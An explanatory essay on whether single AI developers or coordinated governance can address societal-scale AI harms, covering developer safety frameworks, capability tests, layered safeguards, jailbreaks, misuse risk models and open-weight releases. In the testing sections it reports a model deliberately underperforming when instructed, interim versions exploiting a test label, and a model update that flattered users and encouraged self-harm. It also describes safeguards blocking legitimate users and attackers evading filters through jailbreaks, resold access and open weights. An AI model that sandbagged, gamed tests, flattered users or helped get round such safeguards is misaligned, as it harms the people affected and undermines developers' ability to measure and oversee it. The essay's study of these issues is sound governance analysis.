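# Can a single AI developer solve societal-scale safety problems, or do they require coordinated governance?

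## What makes a safety problem societal in scale

A societal-scale safety problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is a harm to large parts of society, including people who never used the system that caused it. Examples include a wave of fraud that AI makes cheap to run and the loss of a whole class of jobs within a few years. People who study AI governance disagree about who can prevent such harms. Some think a single careful company can do most of what is needed through its own conduct. Others think prevention requires coordinated governance, meaning rules or institutions that bind or guide several companies at once, by agreement, law or treaty.

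### Who controls what

A developer is a company or laboratory that trains an AI model and decides how to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are developers, as are DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting contracts.

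The developer has the most control. It selects the training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests, tests it and sets the terms of access. If the model runs only on servers the developer manages, the developer can also watch for misuse (deliberate use of an AI system to do harm), close accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once. A business customer that builds the model into a tutoring app or a bank's help desk chooses the instructions, the data the model can access and the people it serves. Users decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. Governments can require tests, punish harmful conduct and pay for public defences, but the harm often occurs outside the country where the model was developed.

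Decisions about AI safety depend on one another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models them as a game in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general model with some level of safety and performance, and a specialist firm then adapts the model for a particular use. In this game, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, while a suitable standard for both firms improves safety and performance.

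A developer has much less control over an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. Anyone with a copy and some skill can remove the safeguards, the measures that stop a model or its users from causing harm, and the developer cannot make people install a corrected version. Open weights also have large benefits. Researchers can inspect the model, and poorer institutions can adapt it to a minority language, for example, without paying to train one from scratch. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. A safeguard that depends on the developer's servers may therefore not work for long, since a comparable model without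 it may soon be free to download.

### Sorting harms by who is accountable

In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguish harm to individual people from harm to a whole society, and count individual harms as societal once they are widespread enough. They sort these problems with a fault tree, a method from safety engineering that covers every possible failure by asking yes-or-no questions in order and stopping at the first "no".

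| Question | Type of harm if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility | Many firms' trading programs together crash a market |
| Did the creators expect a major effect on society? | Bigger than expected | An advice chatbot spreads through groups of friends, who quit their jobs together |
| Did they expect a substantial risk? | Worse than expected | An email assistant that optimises for user approval makes people distrust each other |
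| Did they intend harm? | Willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable product despite warnings from its staff |
| Do they act for a state? | Criminal weaponization | A criminal adapts delivery-drone software to carry explosives |

Five yeses lead to a sixth type, state weaponization.

For the three types in the middle of the table, a single company made the decisive choices, and better testing or more ethical decisions there could have changed the result. In diffusion of responsibility, no single company has that control. Critch and Russell's real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage. No single program had to be defective for this to happen, and a firm that checked only its own program could have missed the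 danger. Critch and Russell conclude that someone will have to monitor how computer systems interact worldwide, and they want algorithms to be regulated somewhat like food and drugs.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics have done little joint work on the possibility that individually safe systems might be unsafe together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers that connect the two fields, found only six that dealt with it.

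Other classifications also distinguish misuse, which has a clear culprit, from interactions that may have none. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not want, and from systemic risk, which emerges from many systems and institutions without any single actor intending it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from the research literature, codes each risk by who or what causes it and whether on purpose. It consistently codes misuse risks as human and intentional. Among risks from several AI systems interacting, no combination of cause and intent accounts for more than about a third of the entries.

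It matters who can prevent a harm as well as who is accountable for it. A person who uses a chatbot to plan an attack is plainly to blame, but preventing the attack may depend on every company whose chatbot could have helped. Who can prevent a harm therefore depends on how the efforts of different developers combine.

### Safety as a public good

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a company saves money by testing an image generator less, and someone uses the generator to make fake intimate pictures, the harm falls on the person pictured rather than the company.

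Economists call something a public good if one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. A stable climate is the usual example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that much of AI safety is a public good too. Everyone benefits if dangerous systems stay under control, including rivals of the company that paid for the research. Each company and country therefore has a reason to free-ride, enjoying the protection while others pay, and total spending on safety falls short of what all of them would want.

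The fit is imperfect. Blomquist and colleagues note that safety research depends on scarce chips, money and skilled people, and that some of it also makes models more capable, which gives states a reason to keep it secret. They also worry that calling safety everybody's responsibility could take pressure off the few companies and governments that build the most powerful systems. That worry seems partly right to me, because some parties can bear much more responsibility for a shared problem than others.

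The worry has force, because a shared problem can still have very unequal shares of blame.

### Three ways that efforts combine

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. In a weakest-link problem the smallest contribution determines the amount, and in a best-shot problem the largest one does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three rules with a city's defences. The summation rule applies if a wall's strength depends on the builders' total work, the weakest-link rule if attackers climb over at the lowest point, and the best-shot rule if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

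Suppose three AI developers make safety efforts of 9, 6 and 2.

| Change | Efforts | Summation | Best shot | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 6, 2 | 17 | 9 | 2 |
| The most careful developer does more | 10, 6, 2 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| The least careful developer does more | 9, 6, 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 |

When the most careful developer goes from 9 to 10, the sum and the best shot rise, but the weakest link stays at 2, as it would even if that developer went to 100.

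The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to cooperation between countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), and his examples have close parallels in AI. His best-shot example is the knowledge of how to make polio vaccine, which came from research in the United States and which the whole world now uses. Similarly, if one AI laboratory finds a reliable test for dangerous skills in a model and publishes it, the others can copy it.

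Preventing AI models from helping people build weapons is a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only one capable model that will provide it, so safeguards on most models offer little protection if another has none. Barrett also classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, because a pathogen that escapes in one country threatens all the others. He expects countries to spend too little on prevention, which they cannot achieve alone, and more on limiting the damage, such as by stockpiling vaccines.

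The quality of public information depends mostly on the sum of everyone's contributions, as in Barrett's example of greenhouse gas emissions. People get text and pictures from many models, websites and other people. A developer that makes its chatbot more accurate improves only its own share of that supply.

### Why the weakest link is harder than it looks

Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary effort falls short by less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and by more under the best-shot rule. This is because a participant who slacks in a weakest-link problem lowers his own protection, whereas in a best-shot problem everyone can wait for someone else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction in experiments with people, and the results strongly supported it.

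The comfort depends on the participants being fairly alike. In Varian's model, participant *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ* to maximise

*vᵢ P(F) − cᵢ xᵢ*

where *F* is the combined effort (the sum, the maximum or the minimum), *P(F)* is the probability that the system works, *vᵢ* is what success is worth to the participant and *cᵢ* is the cost of a unit of effort. Each extra unit of effort raises *P* by less than the one before, so a participant with higher costs stops sooner. Under the weakest-link rule nobody gains by going beyond the participant who stops first. If all of them value success equally, effort settles at best at the level that suits the one with the highest cost, while the level that is best for the group depends on the average cost. Newcomers can raise the highest cost and can never lower it. Varian accordingly finds that as participants join, a weakest-link system becomes less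 reliable and a summation system more so.

A new AI developer with little money for safety, or little interest in it, can undo the protection created by everyone else's precautions. Well-meaning developers can also cause harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) invokes the "unilateralist's curse": the more well-meaning parties act separately on imperfect knowledge, the more likely one of them is to take a harmful step by mistake. If each developer had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, the chance of at least one such release would be 5% with one developer, about 23% with five and about 40% with ten. Real developers read the same research and may make the same mistakes, so the true figures would differ, but the risk still grows with the number of separate decisions.

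Weakest-link problems can sometimes be solved. Smallpox survived as long as any one country harboured it, and Barrett recounts how poor countries eliminated it with about $100 million of outside help, which benefited the world by about $1.35 billion a year. Even so, the campaign nearly failed. Those countries also wanted to be rid of the disease, whereas a developer that profits from having fewer restrictions may not have a similar motive to fix a safety problem.

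Most real problems mix these types, as Varian says of systems in general. Developing the polio vaccine was a best-shot achievement, but eradicating polio requires every country to succeed. Similarly, one laboratory can invent a safeguard against weapons misuse, but it works only where developers adopt it, and Bengio and colleagues caution that adoption varies widely. The weakest link in this case is the least safeguarded model among those capable enough to help a weapons maker, since a careless developer with a less capable model does no harm of this kind. More models reach that threshold as capabilities spread.

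Blomquist and colleagues conclude from this that the remedy should match the problem. An international agreement is wasted effort where each firm can solve the problem alone, as is work on individual firms where safety depends on all of them.

The dispute is over which remedy will work. In the papers that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* covers, researchers largely agree that competition undermines safety but disagree about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Some people expect careful leading developers to raise standards across the field, which supporters call a race to the top. Others want binding rules, because the least careful developer can ignore a good example. A third group prioritises society's own defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, because a dangerous model will probably get past whatever precautions developers take.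 Still others see concentrated control as a danger in itself, because a body strong enough to restrain every developer might also be strong enough to entrench an authoritarian government. AI Safety Fundamentals, an educational programme, notes this concern even though it argues for limits on competition.

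## What a developer can foresee before release

A developer has the most freedom to change a model before anyone outside the company uses it. It can retrain the model, add safeguards or cancel the release, but it has to know what to look for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each follow a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, the others soon adopted similar ones, and some laws now require such frameworks.

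### How a safety framework works

Biological weapons were among the first dangers developers tested for. Anthropic gave them priority because an attack could do so much damage.

A developer's safety framework starts by describing how a model could lead to harm. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 describes two ways this could happen with chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, use a model to make and deploy a known type of weapon. In the other, a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates uses a model to design a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19. Without the model, that team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

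The developer then sets a threshold, the level of capability at which a model would make that route possible. OpenAI's thresholds, "High" and "Critical", are similar to Anthropic's. A model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help with known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human help.

Testers cannot ask people to build a weapon, so they measure whether a model has skills that a would-be weapons maker probably lacks. OpenAI suspects that novices fail mainly at practical laboratory work, such as finding out why an experiment went wrong. It tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on four sets of questions about such work and reported the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

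| Skill tested | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The thresholds come from the scores of human experts. On three of the tests, the threshold is a score that only about one in five experts beat. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous questions, so its score can understate what it is able to answer. The last column therefore counts every refusal as correct, which gives the highest score Astra could have reached without refusing. On that count Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

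OpenAI also ran four tests for the Critical level, all measuring how well a model predicts the behavior of biological designs. In one, Astra had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function, and it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. It also fell short on the other three, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical.

The threshold a model reaches determines the safeguards it needs. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic's main safeguard against known weapons is a set of classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic exempts some trusted users, pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model against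 theft. For novel weapons, it promises safeguards that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer usually decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, then inform the board and an oversight trust. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report, which must estimate this remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Outsiders can criticise the reasoning, but the decision normally stays with the company, which earns money from the release.

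### Where the tests give unclear answers

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its biology tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the passes didn't show that the risk was high either, because answering questions about an experiment is much easier than doing one. Better evidence comes from wet-lab studies, in which people do laboratory work with a model's help. Anthropic supported a large one, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

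OpenAI has similar difficulties. It thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning models do so well on them that further progress hardly shows. Without those two, Astra would have passed one test and failed one. Three of the tests for the Critical level are new, and OpenAI writes that setting thresholds for them is difficult; it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

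A low score is not always reassuring either. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because a label in the test software let some interim versions of the model work out that only one of the five candidate proteins in each question was correct. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when instructed to. It did not report that Astra did so on its own in the biology tests, but a developer that relies on low scores has to consider the possibility.

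Tests that involve people are harder to game, but they cost more and take longer. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that the company's verdict on novel weapons relied heavily on such tests. Developers now release models so often that by the time a slow test is finished, the model it tested may no longer be their best.

Cybersecurity tests give clearer results than biology tests, because testers can run an attack on a computer and see whether it works, but they cannot safely get such direct evidence about a biological weapon. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, and after more testing it concluded that the model had reached that level. Astra got full marks on a set of 41 known browser flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training, so it built a second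 set from flaws disclosed after the training data ended. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

### What the newest risk reports conclude

OpenAI's September system card and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are easy to misread side by side because the companies rated different things. OpenAI rated what its model can do, and classed Astra's biological capability as High. Anthropic rated the danger that remains once its safeguards are in place. It called the risk from both known and novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to a news item on Webull, a trading platform. The companies largely agree on the capabilities. Both take precautions on the assumption that their best models could help a novice, and both judge that those models fall short of the higher threshold.

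Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers routes to harm, capability thresholds, independent testing and whether the model might underperform on purpose.

Anthropic's verdict on novel weapons depends on very rough estimates, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds also at 1% to 10%. If it succeeds, the chance that someone uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, is 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. For ten such groups, the range is roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the extremes that Mowshowitz reports from Anthropic.

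The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Mowshowitz thinks even the top may be too low, because the field's history suggests that accidental release is more likely than Anthropic assumes. Even if it is called "low", a 1 in 50 chance per decade of something worse than COVID-19 would be one of the most serious dangers a government faces.

Anthropic also had to correct an earlier conclusion. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had one of its models search the transcripts. After excluding flagged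 conversations that came from its own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards, staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Even so, Anthropic changed its February rating from "very low" to "low" and admitted that it now thought other unknown gaps were more likely. The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The mistake was in how the company ran its own safeguards, so better tests of the model would not have revealed it.

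In May 2026, Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for novel weapons from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Its models might well have met the old threshold, since The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks they may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

Anthropic says it changed the wording to better fit the threat it has in mind. That is plausible, since many tools help a biologist significantly without making a catastrophe likely. Mowshowitz replies that companies should honour a threshold even when they think crossing it is harmless, because they commit in advance to resist the excuses that come with a planned release. He still expects Anthropic and OpenAI to respond sensibly to an obvious danger, whatever their thresholds say. But that means relying on their leaders'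 judgement, and thresholds were supposed to reduce that reliance.

### The record of forecasts

A framework also depends on forecasts, because safeguards take time to build. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, did worst. AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

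Todd scored forecasts of measures such as test results and company revenue, which can rise quickly without a matching rise in harm. The forecasting record is still a warning for anyone who plans safeguards around an expected date. A developer that expects a dangerous capability in two years may have no safeguards ready if it arrives in one.

Frameworks partly avoid this problem because their safeguards take effect when a capability appears, whenever that is. They have had some success. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic credits its policy with leading it to develop better classifiers, which it deployed in May 2025 when it could no longer rule out that a model would help novices make biological weapons. Both companies were better at identifying these dangers than at predicting their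 timing.

Developers have found it hard to specify safeguards far in advance. In 2023 Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined and planned to fill them in as it learned more. By 2026 it had decided that a fixed list of controls for future models was too rigid. It now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make for a model's safety. This approach is more flexible but leaves more room to dispute whether the argument is good enough.

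### What a test of the model leaves out

Capability tests measure what a model can do under certain conditions. OpenAI cautions that its test results are a lower bound, because better prompts, extra training or other software could bring out more capability. Tests also cannot measure how many people will try to misuse the model, or what they will combine it with. In Anthropic's calculation for novel weapons, testing the model mainly helps estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chances that someone tries, and that someone uses the result, depend on people and governments.

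Some misuse becomes visible only after release. In September 2026, Anthropic published cases of misuse it had disrupted since December 2025, in areas including fraud, surveillance and biology (Anthropic, 2026). It could study how the people responsible worked only because they were already using its models.

Harms with no attacker are even harder to foresee. A developer that wants to know whether a chatbot will weaken students' writing can check that it explains grammar well and declines to write a whole essay. But the result will also depend on how millions of students use it, what their teachers allow and whether another company's chatbot writes the essay, so no test of one model can settle the question. Frameworks mostly leave such questions out. Anthropic's covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage rules and research on social effects, while OpenAI's system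 card assesses Astra against thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet see its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

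AI developers are in a somewhat better position than early car makers because they can still correct a model after release, at least while it stays on their own servers. But they cannot easily undo the changes people have made because of it. For example, a software update will not bring back the translators a firm has dismissed or the courses a school had before it rebuilt them around a chatbot.

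### Choosing precautions without certainty

Collingridge advised people to make decisions they could easily correct later, rather than rely on better forecasting. Developers can follow this advice by releasing a model to a small group first, or by starting with strict safeguards and relaxing them as evidence comes in.

Supporters of safety frameworks can make a similar reply to all these doubts. A developer does not need to know exactly how likely a harm is. It needs to know enough to choose a sensible precaution. Suppose a harm would cost *L* and has a probability *p*, and a safeguard would prevent a fraction *r* of it at a cost *C*. The safeguard is worth having if

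*r × p × L > C*

Anthropic notes in its August report that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A safeguard that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth tens of billions a year. Even if the true chance were ten times smaller, the safeguard would be worth billions a year, probably far more than it costs to run a classifier. This is roughly why it made sense for both companies to add safeguards before they had proof their models could help a novice.

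The argument is weaker when a precaution has serious drawbacks, as biology safeguards can. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier that blocks every question about toxins would hinder such work. Mowshowitz describes the classifiers that came with Mythos 5 as "draconian". Strict safeguards are easier to justify for a few months than permanently, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models.

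The reply also works only for harms that someone has thought of. A developer that suspects its model could help make a weapon knows roughly what to block, but if it suspects the model will slowly change how people learn or find work, it may have no obvious precaution to take.

Partial knowledge also has less effect outside the company. Anthropic could add its own safeguards on suspicion alone, and did so at what it calls a reasonable cost. It had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the evidence was too ambiguous, and Anthropic wrote in February that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

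## Blocking misuse, and where blocked users go

A developer can add safeguards to its own model at several points between the training data and the answer a user sees. Good safeguards stop most people from misusing the model, but some of the people they stop will look for another model.

### Layers of protection

A language model learns most of what it knows from its training text, so the earliest safeguard is to filter out documents on dangerous subjects before training starts. *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. That is plausible, because developing a weapon takes a lot of specialised knowledge, whereas a model can pick up insults from almost any kind of text. But the training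 text is so large that nobody can be sure of finding every harmful document.

The developer can also train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the knowledge, so a user may find a wording, called a jailbreak, that gets it out. Developers attack their own models and train them to resist the attacks that worked, but outsiders keep finding new ones. Bengio and colleagues report that in late 2025, attackers who had ten tries at getting past a model's safeguards still succeeded about half the time, although the rate was falling.

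Filters, such as Anthropic's classifiers, work at two points in the conversation. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model. An output filter checks the request and the answer together, so it can catch a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking question. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a filter can also use signals from inside the model while the model is running.

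A developer can verify its customers' identities, as banks have to, so that someone who loses an account for misuse can't simply open another. It can also reserve its models' riskiest abilities for users it has vetted.

Each of these safeguards has gaps, so developers combine them, an approach called defence in depth. Suppose three layers each miss one dangerous request in five. If the misses are unrelated, only 8 dangerous requests in 1,000 get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But a request disguised well enough to get past the input filter may also get past the model and the output filter. If everything that passed the first layer also passed the other two, 200 in 1,000 would get through, and the extra layers would add nothing. Real systems fall between these two cases, so a developer has to test the layers together.

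### From safeguard tests to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to cause harm. Once a model has that ability, the safety case has to rely on safeguards. Shah and colleagues write that attacking the safeguards shows how hard it is for a user to access a dangerous ability, but researchers still need better ways to relate this difficulty to the overall risk.

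*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through one way an imaginary developer could show that the harm its AI assistant is expected to add stays below some threshold. The developer could measure that harm in deaths or dollars per year.

Experts first write a set of requests that an attacker would need the assistant to answer. A "red team", paid for defeating the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. It also records the time each tester spends, which gives a curve relating effort to the number of requests fulfilled. Account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account instead of banning them. It then adds the time needed to get a new one, which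 a separate team measures.

The next step turns time into risk. The expected harm per year is

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. The integral is just the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates *R* with the protected assistant available, then without it, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

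Safeguards reduce *p(t)* by making attackers spend longer to get the same help. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can make use of two a day, which takes 50 days with an unprotected assistant. If the red team's results suggest that getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 70 days, the novice needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success. In general,

*p*<sub>protected</sub>*(r/Q + E(r)) = p*<sub>unprotected</sub>*(r/Q)*

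where *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many of them the attacker can use per day and *E(r)* is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for all of them. Many attackers will give up before day 120, so the average chance of success falls.

Some invented figures show how the calculation ends. Say there are ten attempts a year, and a success would cause $10 billion of damage.

| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
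|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | $100 million | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | $1 billion | $900 million |
| Protected assistant | 0.2% | $200 million | $100 million |

The developer would release the assistant if its threshold were $150 million, but not if it were $50 million.

Safeguards can also fail after release, so the red team keeps testing them. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone found a universal jailbreak, a simple method that works on any request. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices needed time to use the help. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would therefore act before the risk crossed the threshold.

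The result depends heavily on assumptions about attackers. The model covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. It assumes they ask for the same things in the same order whether or not safeguards are in place, and that the assistant affects their chances only by changing how much time they need. It also assumes a fixed number of independent attempts per year, so nobody tries because of news of a jailbreak or learns from someone else's failure. The red team must be more skilled than the novices on average and at least as well equipped. Clymer and colleagues admit some assumptions are false, but say a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

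This model does not cover a well-funded team of biologists, the kind of attacker in Anthropic's scenario for novel weapons. The developer would need a separate argument that its assistant adds little to what such a team can already do. The method also suits slow projects better than harms that take only a few requests or happen within days, which would leave the developer no time to react. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It is probably more useful for finding which safeguards matter most than for proving that the risk is below a particular level.

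When the comparison is with a world without the assistant, a careful developer's safety case can improve because the world has become more dangerous. Suppose a rival releases a poorly protected model that raises the novices' chance of success to 0.2% even if they never use the careful developer's assistant. Expected damage without the assistant is now $200 million, the same as with it, so by this comparison the assistant adds no expected damage.

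Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that successive releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each looks acceptable on its own. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. If ten developers set themselves the same threshold and each added slightly less risk than that, the total could be almost ten times the threshold.

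### The cost to legitimate users

Safeguards also block people with good reasons for asking. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, a set of tests on national security and public safety, is meant to measure refusals of legitimate requests as well as harmful answers, because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe if testers counted only harmful answers.

Even an accurate filter can block many more honest users than dangerous ones, because honest users are far more common. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a month, and 100 come from people planning harm. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

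That might be justified if it prevents a pandemic. It is harder to defend in cybersecurity, where a company testing its own network and a criminal planning to break into it may ask the same question, and where most successful attacks do far less damage than a pandemic would. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about coding ability, which is very valuable to honest programmers and also useful to hackers. Removing it would hurt both. Shah and colleagues would ideally like to make a model forget dangerous skills, but they say this has so far proved technically difficult and might damage too many beneficial uses.

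Identity checks can reduce the number of legitimate users who are blocked, because a developer can relax its filters for a laboratory it knows. They help less when a student or independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them. Some of these users will switch to a model with fewer restrictions, so the careful developer loses honest customers as well as dangerous ones.

### Where blocked users go

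Displacement is the movement of blocked users to another developer's model. Safeguards differ enough between developers to make switching worthwhile. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) found that the cost of defeating them varied more than a hundredfold between leading developers.

Attackers do use these alternatives. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining hacking software, originally written for security testing, with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. Reselling defeats identity checks because the developer checks the person who opened the account, but someone else uses it.

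The agency's report does not show how many of these attackers had first tried a well-protected model. Some may have chosen an open-weight model because it was cheaper. The agency also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability. They had gained speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost. A developer's refusal to help might have slowed them down without stopping them.

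Displacement is hard to measure because developers can't see what blocked users do on a competitor's models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may go elsewhere to avoid its monitoring. If a developer detects less misuse after tightening its safeguards, it may have stopped the attackers or may just no longer be able to see them.

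Some blocked users give up. A teenager who asks for help with a fake nude image on impulse may not look for another tool, and a fraudster who switches to another model may get less convincing messages. Looking for an alternative also takes time and can attract attention. Displacement is therefore rarely complete, but it is likely to be greatest among determined attackers, who are also the most dangerous.

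### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is an especially convenient alternative, because a user can run it without any company watching. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

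The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that filters, monitoring and account bans depend on controlling access to the model. Refusal training is the only safeguard released with the weights, and when AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026, their safeguards barely hindered the tests.

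A developer can still look for indirect signs of misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest studying how people abuse similar closed models and tracking altered copies on public websites. But neither method reveals what someone does on a private computer.

Running and altering the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits how many people can misuse them on their own. Tse and colleagues point out that this barrier is weaker than it looks, because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. Everyone else can then use that version without knowing how to make it.

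Closed models do not have a price advantage either. In one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although that model did not get as far.

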